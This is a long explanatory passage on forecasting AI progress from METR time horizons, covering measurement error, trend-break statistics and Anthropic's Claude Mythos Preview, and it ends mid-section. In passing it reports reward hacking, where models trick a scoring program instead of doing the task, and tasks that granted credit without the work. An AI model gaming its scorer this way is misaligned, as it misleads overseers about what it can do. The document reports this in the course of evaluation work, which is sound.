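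Very easy tasks can distort the result too. In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect ones. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A steep curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a one-minute task. When the model does fail one, the fit can account for it only by making the whole curve shallower, so the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

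### What changes of method did to the scores

METR and outside analysts have recalculated time horizons in several ways, often from the same test runs. The table shows how much recent models' 50% horizons changed.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| New set of tasks, January 2026 | GPT-5 up 55%, Opus 4.5 up 11% | +0.6, +0.2 |
| Correcting METR's regularization error | Down by up to 20% | −0.3 |
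| Using other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% | −0.6 |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Opus 4.6 down 25% to 40% | −0.4 to −0.7 |
| Counting people's failed attempts | Up 28% to 47% | +0.4 to +0.6 |

The first row comes from the move to Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring was faulty, or a model could get credit without doing the work. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. With older models scoring lower and newer ones higher, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and therefore a slightly different underlying trend.

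METR's regularization, a penalty meant to keep fitted curves from taking extreme shapes, mistakenly pushed every slope toward zero. This made the curves too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. METR corrected the error on March 3, 2026. The first four horizons in the earlier table predate the correction.

Barry then tried about a dozen other ways to fit the curve. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were lower than METR's. A simple method that gives every model the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

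In October 2026, Fithian and Nguyen modified that method. They dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Instead, they used a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, together with item-response theory, which exam boards use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. On their curve, difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so AI can easily jump across that range. The change considerably altered the estimated horizons of GPT-4-era models, but for the strongest models the new curves almost coincided with the old one.

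That is reassuring about the published scores, but it is little evidence about future ones. Fithian and Nguyen point out that the rise in difficulty with task length could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, where there were no tasks to measure it. If it flattens, a jump from 10 hours to 40 could reflect only a small improvement in ability.

The human times can be too high or too low. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates METR uses when it has no successful attempt fall within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose times came out too high by chance, so the best models' horizons are probably too high as well. To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated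 back to zero noise. The result is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

ErnestScribbler found a bias in the opposite direction. Averaging only the successful human attempts leaves out people who worked for hours and then failed. Counting them raises the estimated task lengths and therefore the horizons. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

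Doubling times can survive errors this large because they depend only on the ratios between horizons. On a logarithmic scale the trend is

log₂ *H* = *a* + *t*/*d*,

where *d* is the doubling time. If every horizon is twice as high as it should be, *a* goes up by 1 and *d* stays the same. An error changes *d* only if it grows or shrinks as models improve. ErnestScribbler names one that might, and that the public data can't settle: METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the measured growth.

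The finding that doubling times move by less than 10% applies to changes in the human times, but changing the tasks moved the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%.

### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues extended the measurements to much harder work in their update of November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. The reported doubling time of about 3.6 months lies between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. METR still finds roughly the same pace with much longer tasks, so the earlier trend is less likely to have been a product of the old task set.

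The update's title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One likely reason is the amount of skilled work needed to time people on long tasks. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task, so timing a single 40-hour task would take about 160 hours, and more if some attempts failed.

Scoring is a second difficulty, because a program can check whether code runs but not whether a research idea is worth pursuing. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

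### Biases that come with a release

The errors described so far would affect a score even if the developer had no stake in it. Other errors come from how companies train, test and announce models.

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model may remember an answer instead of working it out. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Barry removed them and recalculated every model's horizon. Most horizons changed by 5% to 10%, in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

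Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. On four of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. The tasks all involve optimizing something, which Opus 4.6 also does well elsewhere, so Barry thought the scores were probably legitimate. But if five tasks can change a horizon by 40%, contamination of five tasks would be enough to create a false surprise.

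A developer can also raise a score without seeing the test questions. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by shash42, pointed out that METR had only a small number of tasks that take a few hours, that many of these were cybersecurity contests, and that their topics were public. Training on cybersecurity contests might therefore lengthen a model's measured horizon much more than it improved general ability. This would be hard to detect, since the model really would be better at the tasks.

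A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and feeds results back to it. METR ran five models on the same tasks in its old testing system, Vivaria, and in its new one, Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes in Vivaria to 164 in Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of this was chance, but o3 and GPT-4o did better in Vivaria by a statistically significant margin. A model can also run out of its allowance of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, before finishing a task. METR checks for this and for reward hacking, in which a model tricks the scoring program instead of doing the task. If two companies publish scores from their own scaffolds with different token allowances, part of the gap between the scores may come from the setup.

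Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose a company runs five benchmarks and announces only the best result. With the scatter of 0.75 doublings and the correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example, the announced score will be too high by about 0.4 doublings on average, or roughly 30%, even if every test was fair. This is a reason to give more weight to benchmarks the forecaster named before the release and to scores from outside testers. METR says it publishes a horizon for any public model once it has an estimate it is confident in.

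Outside testing doesn't remove the problem when the developer controls the evidence. When METR assessed Anthropic, it let the company redact non-public information but kept the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Readers of that report can at least tell where evidence is missing, whereas a developer can leave tests that went badly out of a launch announcement.

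Using the wrong date can also create a false surprise. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and METR posted its horizon on February 3, 2026. If horizons double every four months, a forecaster who used the posting date would place the model about 0.6 doublings too low against the trend. Some models go months without a score, which doesn't mean they would score low. In August 2026, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without one.

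A company may have internal models that are more capable than any public one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff credited their largest speed-ups to internal models. This doesn't affect a thesis about publicly available models, but if the thesis is about the most capable AI in existence, every public score is a lower bound. An unusually high score may then mean only that a company released its model sooner after training than usual.

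### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.5

Forecasters can check a surprising score against the same model's results on other tests. In December 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. That was further above the trend than the model's other scores, and people disagreed about why. Some suspected Anthropic had trained for the test. Others thought Opus 4.5 had failed some very easy tasks, which would have flattened the curve fitted to its results and raised its horizon without any intent to mislead.

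Barry's later tests don't support either explanation. Removing the public tasks or giving models perfect results on short tasks made a large difference only for Opus 4.6. But those tests used the revised task set, and removing public tasks can't show whether a company trained on the topics of the private tasks.

METR's January revision suggests another explanation, that much of the apparent jump came from an underestimate of the earlier model. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 was 1.1 doublings ahead of GPT-5, which had come out about three and a half months earlier. On the new tasks it was only 0.6 doublings ahead, mainly because GPT-5's estimated horizon had risen so much. A doubling time of 131 days would predict a gain of about 0.8 doublings over that period. A forecaster who looked for errors only in the new model's score would have missed the underestimate.

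Two measures can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a model that is unusually good at programming should stand out more on its time horizon than on a capability index. The most useful comparison is with a different set of tasks that test the same skill.

Agreement between measures can also mislead, because measures that respond to the same kind of training provide less evidence than independent ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both areas with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark that gives models no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data and so had little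 chance of detecting one.

### From measurement error to scatter

The forecaster can now replace the assumed scatter with one that reflects the quality of the new score. The natural starting point is *s*, the standard deviation of earlier models' scores around the trend. Since those scores contained measurement error, *s* already includes it, and adding the new score's error on top would count some of it twice. The right step is to take out the typical error of the old scores, *m*₀, and put in the error of the new one, *m*₁:

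σ² = *s*² − *m*₀² + *m*₁².

In the invented case, *s* is 0.75. Suppose the earlier scores had errors of 0.5 doublings, like those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and the new score has an error of 0.9, like that of Opus 4.6. Then

σ² = 0.5625 − 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.12,

so σ is about 1.06 doublings. The likelihood ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.7, and the forecaster moves from 30% to 43%. The earlier answer of 57% is right only if METR measured the new model as precisely as the old ones.

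Errors that mostly go in one direction need different treatment, because they shift the score as well as making it less certain. Only the difference in bias between the new model and the old ones matters, since a bias common to all leaves the number of doublings unchanged. If the forecaster thinks the new horizon is inflated by 25% more than the earlier ones, the 40 hours should count as 32. The probability of the fast trend then rises only to 39%.

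METR's error intervals are probably too wide for comparing models. They show how far a model's time horizon might move with an entirely new set of tasks, but all the models took mostly the same tasks, and an unusually easy set raises all their scores together. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so the intervals don't show how much of the error is shared. A forecaster could estimate the shared part from METR's public data by drawing random sets of tasks, re-estimating every model's horizon on each set, and measuring how much the gaps between models vary.

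The same numbers can be used to estimate the new model's true horizon. Without measurement error, models would scatter around the trend by the square root of 0.5625 − 0.25, or about 0.56 doublings. That is less than the error of 0.9 doublings in the new score, so most of the score's distance from either trend is likely to be error. Averaged over the two trends, the best estimate of the true horizon is about 21 hours, a little over half the published 40. The forecaster should use something closer to 21 hours if the thesis is about what the model can do, but 40 if it is about the number METR publishes.

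## How can an outlier be told from a change in the trend?

A surprisingly high score can come from measurement error, which doesn't carry over to the next model, or from a better training method, which may raise the scores of every later model. The forecaster in the invented case needs to know which caused the 40-hour score, because a measurement error wouldn't change the later dates in the forecast, while a better training method could bring them forward by years. Statisticians have several methods for telling the two apart in a time series (a set of measurements ordered by date), but nearly all of them need data from after the surprise.

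### Three patterns that fit the same score

Let *y*(*t*) be the best model's time horizon *t* months after the 10-hour model came out, counted in doublings above 10 hours. On a steady exponential trend, *y* rises in a straight line, *y*(*t*) = *bt*, where *b* is the number of doublings per month. A surprising release at date τ can depart from that line in three ways:

- Outlier: *y*(*t*) = *bt* + ω at *t* = τ, and *bt* at every other date.
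- Level shift: *y*(*t*) = *bt* before τ, and *bt* + ω from τ onward.
- Slope change: *y*(*t*) = *bt* up to some date *s*, and *bt* + δ(*t* − *s*) after it.

Here ω is the size of a jump, and δ is the number of extra doublings per month. *Detecting shocks* (1997), a paper on outliers and breaks in time series, also adds one parameter to the model for each kind of event. One free parameter is enough to fit one surprising score exactly.

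If the slow trend, with its 8-month doubling time, held until the 10-hour model, then *b* is 1/8 and the trend predicts 0.5 doublings at month 4. The new model scored 2 doublings. An outlier or a level shift with ω = 1.5 fits this exactly. So does a slope change that began at month 0 with δ = 1.5/4 = 0.375, which raises the slope from 0.125 to 0.5 doublings a month, or one doubling every two months.

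Even if the slope did change, the date of the change is uncertain. If the pace changed two months before the release instead of four, a doubling time of about five weeks would fit the 40-hour result equally well. The next model, four months later, should then score about 450 hours.

*Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (Chen and Liu, 1993) derives formulas for the size of four kinds of disturbance, including outliers and level shifts. It shows that at the last point of a series, all four formulas give the same number, the amount by which that point missed the forecast. No calculation on the series alone can then identify the type of disturbance.

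### The next model's score

The three patterns part company at the next release. This table shows what each predicts if a new model comes out every four months.

| Pattern | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 40 hours | 20 hours | 28 hours |
| Level shift | 40 hours | 57 hours | 80 hours |
| Slope change | 40 hours | 160 hours | 640 hours |

The forecaster must assign probabilities to the three patterns before the month-8 model arrives, relying mostly on evidence from outside the series. A wide confidence interval around the 40-hour estimate favors an outlier, as does a history in which most large jumps did not last. If the developer used a new training method that others could copy, that favors a level shift or a slope change. Suppose the forecaster assigns 50% to an outlier, 35% to a level shift and 15% to a slope change.

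The month-8 model then scores 57 hours, which is 2.5 doublings above 10 hours. The outlier pattern predicted 1 doubling, the level shift 2.5 and the slope change 4. With the same normal scatter of 0.75 doublings, the score is 2 standard deviations above the first prediction, exactly on the second, and 2 below the third. The heights of the three bell curves at this score are therefore in the ratio 0.135 : 1 : 0.135. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.068, 0.350 and 0.020. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 15% for an outlier, 80% for a level shift and 5% for a slope change.

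Other scores would have led elsewhere:

| Score at month 8 | Outlier | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 20 hours | 91% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| 34 hours | 59% | 41% | 0.3% |
| 57 hours | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| 160 hours | 0.1% | 24% | 76% |

A score of 34 hours would rule out the slope change, but it lies halfway between the outlier and level-shift predictions, so the odds between those two would stay at 50 to 35.

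This calculation is somewhat too confident because it ignores the error in the size of the jump, which the forecaster estimated from one noisy score. Including that error raises the standard deviation of the level-shift prediction for month 8 to about 1.06 doublings. The standard deviation of the slope-change prediction rises more, to about 1.68, because projecting the estimated pace over twice the time doubles the effect of any error in it. The weights after a 57-hour score are then 19%, 69% and 12%. The level shift is still well ahead, but the slope change has more than twice the weight it had in the simpler calculation.

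A chart that shows only record-setting models can hide the most useful evidence. If the 40-hour score was an outlier, the next model should score about 20 hours, which would not be a record and so would not appear. The slow trend would not reach 40 hours until month 16, so for a year the chart would show no newer model to suggest that the 40-hour score was an outlier. The forecaster should therefore compare the surprising score with the scores of all comparable later releases. Those scores can be slow to arrive. Claude Opus 4.7 and the two other models missing from METR's results in August 2026 still had no time horizon in October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

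### How far each pattern moves a date

A level shift brings every later forecast date forward by the same amount, the size of the jump multiplied by the doubling time. Here that is 1.5 doublings × 8 months = 12 months. After a slope change, each further doubling takes 2 months instead of 8, so the forecast dates move forward by another 6 months with every doubling.

| Time horizon | Outlier | Level shift | Slope change |
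|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | Month 24 | Month 12 | Month 6 |
| 320 hours | Month 40 | Month 28 | Month 10 |
| 1,280 hours | Month 56 | Month 44 | Month 14 |

For a distant milestone, whether the trend jumped or changed slope (the last two columns) matters far more than whether the 40-hour score was real. A model is likely to reach 1,280 hours by month 24 only if the slope changed, so the probability of that milestone was roughly 15% after the 40-hour score. The 57-hour score was nearly three times what the old trend predicted, but it should lower that probability to between 5% and 12%, because it is evidence for a jump and against a slope change.

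### Weighing the patterns as the data arrive

Standard forecasting formulas handle these events badly. Exponential smoothing, for instance, forecasts from an average of past values that gives the most weight to recent ones, and *On detecting and estimating a major level or slope change* (1989) notes that it adapts poorly to a major change in level or slope. In the 1970s Harrison and Stevens took a different approach. They modeled each kind of event explicitly and used successive data points to calculate its probability. Their 1976 version is called a multi-process model. Oakley (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models*, applied it to the urine output of patients recovering from heart surgery, where a sudden change can be a stray reading or a change in kidney function. It works as follows:

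1. Before each reading, assign a probability to four possibilities: a routine reading, an outlier, a level change and a growth change. Oakley used 97.5% for routine and about 0.8% for each of the others.
2. Make a separate forecast for each. The outlier forecast assumes much larger measurement noise, and the other two let the level or the growth rate move much further than usual.
3. When the reading arrives, multiply each probability by the height of its forecast curve at that value, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.
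4. When the following reading arrives, use it to recalculate the probabilities for the previous one.

The forecaster in the invented case did step 4 by hand. A full version also has to limit the number of combinations, because four possibilities at each reading make 16 combinations after two readings and 4^*t* after *t*. Oakley kept the 16 combinations for the latest two readings and merged those that differed only in the older one.

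In one patient's record, the reading at hour 25 was 1.10 milliliters per kilogram, when the routine forecast was between about 0.3 and 0.45. The model split its probability among the three kinds of event and gave an outlier the most. The next reading was 0.35, which raised the probability of an outlier to almost 100%. At hour 71 there was another high reading, and the model again gave an outlier the highest probability. But the next reading was also high, and the model switched to a level change, from about 0.29 to 1.15. In both cases one more reading was enough to identify the event, though the model's initial classification of the second was wrong.

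The AI case is harder for two reasons. The patient's jumps were far larger than the ordinary noise, while the 40-hour score is only 2 standard deviations above the slow trend. The patient's readings also came every hour, often enough to show what routine variation looked like. With a short series, the probabilities in step 1 are largely guesses, and the answer depends on them. (Oakley chose them for illustration rather than estimating them.) If the forecaster had started with weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, the 57-hour score would have left the outlier at 41% and the level shift at only 57%.

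### Searching a whole series for jumps

Chen and Liu's procedure works on a complete series and assumes no prior probabilities. It fits a model to the series, calculates how far each point is from the model's forecast, and tests every date for every type of disturbance. The test statistic is the estimated size of the disturbance divided by its standard error. If the largest statistic exceeds a cut-off, the procedure removes that disturbance from the data and searches again.

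One large outlier can distort the fitted trend and inflate the estimated noise, which can hide other outliers or make ordinary points look like outliers. Chen and Liu therefore added two more stages. The first re-estimates all the suspected disturbances together and drops any that fall below the cut-off. The second repeats the search using the cleaner estimates of the trend and noise.

For independent scatter around a known trend, the formulas are simple. The estimated size of a level shift is the average miss from the date of the shift onward, and its test statistic after *n* scores is

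(average miss) × √*n* / σ.

Chen and Liu recommend a cut-off between 2.5 and 2.9 for short series. In the invented case, the miss is 1.5 doublings and σ is 0.75, so the statistic is 2.0 after the 40-hour score, too low to count as a disturbance of any kind. The 57-hour score, which is also on the new level, raises the statistic to 2.8, within that range. If the month-12 model stays on the new level by scoring 80 hours, the statistic will rise to 3.5, clearly above the range.

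In their simulations with 100 points, when a disturbance was 3 standard deviations in size, the procedure found the right type at the right date only about 50% to 60% of the time, at cut-offs of 2.75 and 3.0. For disturbances of 4 or 5 standard deviations, the rate was mostly 85% to 99%. The shortest series they simulated had 50 points. In a companion paper on forecasting, Chen and Liu (1993) found that there may be too little information near the end of a series to determine the type at all, and suggested that this justifies combining statistical forecasts with human judgment.

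The procedure can find only the types of events on its list. Chen and Liu tested it on the monthly sales of American variety stores from 1967 to 1979. When they left level shifts off the list, it found six outliers, three of them in consecutive months of 1976. When they included level shifts, it needed only three events to fit the same data, one of them a permanent drop of about 16% in April 1976. Similarly, a forecaster who dismisses every high score as a fluke will record a run of flukes in the same direction. Chen and Liu's list doesn't include slope changes, so a lasting change of pace could look like a series of level shifts. The fourth type on their list is a temporary change, a jump that fades. With the value they recommend, the jump would keep 70% of its size from one release to the next, and the month-8 model would score about 41 hours, between the outlier and level-shift predictions.

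### Estimating how long the current trend has lasted

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, tracked a different quantity, the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. After each new value, their algorithm updates the probability of every possible run length:

1. For each run length, predict the next value using only the data from that run.
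2. When the value arrives, multiply the probability of each run length by how well it predicted the value.
3. Split each result in two. A share *H*, called the hazard rate, goes to the possibility that a new run now begins, and the remaining 1 − *H* goes to the possibility that the old run continues.
4. Rescale so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

If changes come at random, once every λ observations on average, *H* is 1/λ. The algorithm assumes that values within a run vary independently around a fixed average, so a forecaster can't give it time horizons that keep rising. The forecaster can instead use each score's distance from the old trend, so that a level shift appears as a lasting change in the average. To make a slope change appear this way, the forecaster can use the gain from one model to the next.

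Suppose that scores are measured as distances from the slow trend, that one release in ten brings a change, and that the new levels vary around the old trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. The probability that the level has changed is then 20% after the 40-hour score, 62% after a 57-hour score and 91% after an 80-hour score. If only one release in a hundred brings a change, the probabilities are 2%, 12% and 46%. With so few scores, the hazard rate matters as much as the data, and a series containing one or two changes can't determine it. Adams and MacKay demonstrated the algorithm on much longer records, including 4,050 measurements from drilling a well, for which they set λ to 250.

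Their version also has no category for outliers. It treats an extreme score as either ordinary scatter or the start of a new run, so a single outlier can look like a change followed by a change back. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) adds outliers to the method. Even then, a forecaster needs a later score to distinguish an outlier from a new run.

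### Breaks at an unknown date

Economists often use a test that Richard Quandt proposed in 1960. For each possible break date, the analyst fits one straight line to the data before it and another to the data after it, then calculates how much better the two lines fit than a single line. The test statistic is the largest of these improvements. The analyst usually excludes break dates in roughly the first and last 15% of the series, because a line fits two points perfectly even if the trend hasn't changed. The test therefore can't detect a break at the most recent release.

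Confirming a change in the trend can take a long time. Suppose that models come out every four months with a scatter of 0.75 doublings around the trend, and that the forecaster already knows the old pace and the date of the break. If the doubling time falls from 8 months to 4, the new slope will be two standard errors from the old one after five models, spanning 16 months. If it falls from 8 months to 6, reaching that point takes ten models and three years. With that many models, the forecaster would still detect the change only about half the time.

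Analysts also need a higher cut-off when they test many dates and report the most extreme result. In a series of 50 points with independent normal noise and no outliers, the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard deviations gives a 5% chance of a false alarm at one date chosen in advance, but a 92% chance of at least one across all 50. In Chen and Liu's simulations, keeping false alarms for outliers at 5% required cut-offs between 3.0 and 4.0, depending on the series. SAS's *Detecting Outliers*, a guide to the company's statistical software, advises analysts to search for only a small number of level shifts unless they have evidence for more.

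People who choose a break by eye make the same error without calculating anything. They see a high score, look back for the point where the line seems to steepen, and measure the pace from there. That point tends to be a model that scored unusually low. On the slow trend, two models released a year apart should differ by 1.5 doublings. If the earlier one is one standard deviation below the trend and the later one is one above it, they differ by 3 doublings, which matches the pace of the fast trend even though the underlying trend hasn't changed.

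This worry applies to METR's January estimates of the doubling time, because they depend heavily on the starting year. A break date is better justified if it rests on evidence other than the scores, such as the introduction of a new training method. The forecaster can also average over all the plausible dates, as Adams and MacKay's algorithm does, instead of keeping the one that fits best. A stricter check is whether a curve with a break predicts scores that were not used to fit it.

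### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI carried out that check in April 2026 on four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning a constant pace. Another used separate lines for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and for all other models. A third could have a break at whatever date fitted best. The other five bent upward, ranging from a line with slight acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

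A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later data. For time horizons, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. It then repeated this, adding one model at a time to the fitting data until the end of the series, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. The main comparison used errors over the next six months, a period Epoch AI chose in advance. It also tested whether removing a single model, or a block of a tenth of the data, would have changed which curve predicted best.

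On the three measures other than WeirdML V2, the pair of lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models had jumped above the earlier trend (a level shift) and were also improving two to three times as fast (a slope change). A forecaster who treats the three patterns as mutually exclusive would miss this combination. After such a break, it would be hard to tell from the next score how much of the gain came from each change.

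The study selected models in four ways, and its broad conclusions held in all four. One way included only record-setting models, so an outlier could exclude later models that scored lower. Another avoided this problem by including all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The evidence that progress accelerated is much stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of the acceleration. On any one measure, several of the upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The shape matters for long-range forecasts, because two lines imply a new constant pace while a hyperbola implies that the pace keeps rising. The 19 months of data after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 were not enough to distinguish between these shapes.

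Cross-validation also removes only part of the advantage of hindsight. Each curve was tested on models it had not been fitted to, but Epoch AI chose the list of curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had done well. The dividing line has a plausible cause, which makes it more credible than a date picked from a chart. But as Epoch AI points out, developers also began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months, so the study can't show that reasoning alone caused the faster pace.

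### A forecast of a plateau

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off, though two of them could bend downward. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, had argued in February that a plateau fitted METR's data just as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

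*h*(*d*) = γ × σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂).

Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the release date, γ is the ceiling that horizons approach, and σ now stands for the S-shaped function. Growth in *h* is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling. Ge and colleagues dated that point to June 6, 2025, which meant growth had already begun to slow.

Their main explanation used a second, more detailed curve that multiplies the underlying model's ability by a factor for reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They proved that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows roughly exponentially as long as new S-curves keep starting to rise, and flattens after the last one. On this account, the underlying models passed their inflection point in November 2024, but gains from reasoning masked the slowdown. Reasoning would pass its own inflection point in June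 2026, and progress would then level off unless there was another breakthrough of similar size.

The first curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not fair, because they minimized errors in the horizon itself while METR minimized errors in its logarithm. Minimizing errors in the horizon itself also gives the newest models almost all the influence on the fit, since missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% adds 900 times as much squared error as missing a 5-minute horizon by 10%. The apparent slowdown therefore depends on a few models from 2025, and Ge and colleagues did not test the curve on any models left out of the fit.

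Later models provide that test. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the June 2025 inflection point, which falls between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. Their horizons were about 1.5 and 2.3 hours on the tasks METR then used, so the ceiling should be roughly 3 to 4.6 hours. In December, before the paper appeared but after its data ended, METR had already estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though the wide interval around that estimate made it weak evidence against the curve. o3 and GPT-5 scored higher on METR's new tasks, which would raise the ceiling to between 4 and 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours in February, twice as long as GPT-5.2 two months earlier, as Understanding AI noted. Its interval began at about 5 hours, so this result did not exclude the curve either, but METR's early figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May was higher still. By the autumn, GPT-6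 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, far above any ceiling the curve allows.

The second curve takes longer to test because it stays close to METR's original exponential, which doubled every seven months, until about July 3, 2026. Extended from GPT-5's original score, that exponential reaches about 9 hours in October 2026, and the plateau forecast is lower. A working week is more than four times as long, so even the exponential, which Ge and colleagues considered too optimistic, was too low. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but this changed the scores of recent models by much less than a factor of four.

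This failure doesn't rule out a plateau at a higher level. METR rejects S-curves for its data because small differences in the early scores can lead to wildly different ceilings. The reason is that far below its inflection point an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential:

γ × σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂) ≈ γ × e^(δ₂) × e^(δ₁*d*).

Only the product γ × e^(δ₂) affects the early part of the curve. Doubling the ceiling γ and lowering δ₂ by 0.69 leaves every early prediction unchanged, so early scores contain almost no information about where growth will stop.

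Ge and colleagues presented the plateau as a plausible alternative and said they did not intend a rigorous forecast. Their prediction also held only if there was no new breakthrough, and they left it to others to judge whether one was likely. Someone could therefore still defend the theory by arguing that a breakthrough arrived in 2026. Forecasters could have tested that defense only if someone had defined what counts as a breakthrough before the new models came out.

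## What did Claude Mythos Preview show about the pace of progress?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose capabilities were well above the trend of the company's earlier models. Forecasters had to decide whether it was an outlier, a one-time jump or the start of a faster pace, with no later models to compare it with. Good evidence from outside testers took seven months to arrive.

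### A bend in Anthropic's own trend

The *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the earlier Claude models that had set a record on the index and another to the later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 would mean the pace had doubled.

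Anthropic tried three dates for the break between the lines, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. A simplified calculation shows why the date matters so much. If progress runs at *r* times its old pace for *m* months, the newest model ends up

(*r* − 1) × *m*

months ahead of the old trend. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rose 13.6 points a year, which is a lead of about 5.1 months. If the pace changed at Claude Opus 4.6, two months before, *r* must be about 3.6 to produce that lead. If it changed at Opus 4.5, four and a half months before, *r* is only 2.1.

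A high final score raises the second slope even if the pace hasn't changed, so these ratios could not distinguish a slope change from an outlier or a level shift. Anthropic said it did not know whether the new trend would continue. The score was also imprecise because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and described the resulting error bars as quite large.

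The cause of the bend mattered to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The April version gave the example of the pace doubling for reasons related to automation. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

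Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers behind the gains it could identify, who had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more detail but did not publish it, because the research was sensitive. It also argued that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from earlier, weaker models. Staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Anthropic also followed up on early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were smaller than they had first seemed, or of a different kind.

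Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 soon afterward and placed it only 1.0 point above the old trend line, which was less than a month ahead and within the margin of error. Whatever had raised Mythos Preview's score had not yet raised the scores of all Anthropic's new models. This was evidence against a general speed-up, but it did little to show that the Mythos score was a fluke, because Mythos was a new and larger family of models. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, which used only record-setting models.

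### Seven months ahead, or one

*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, compared Mythos Preview with models from all developers. The results depended heavily on the comparison.

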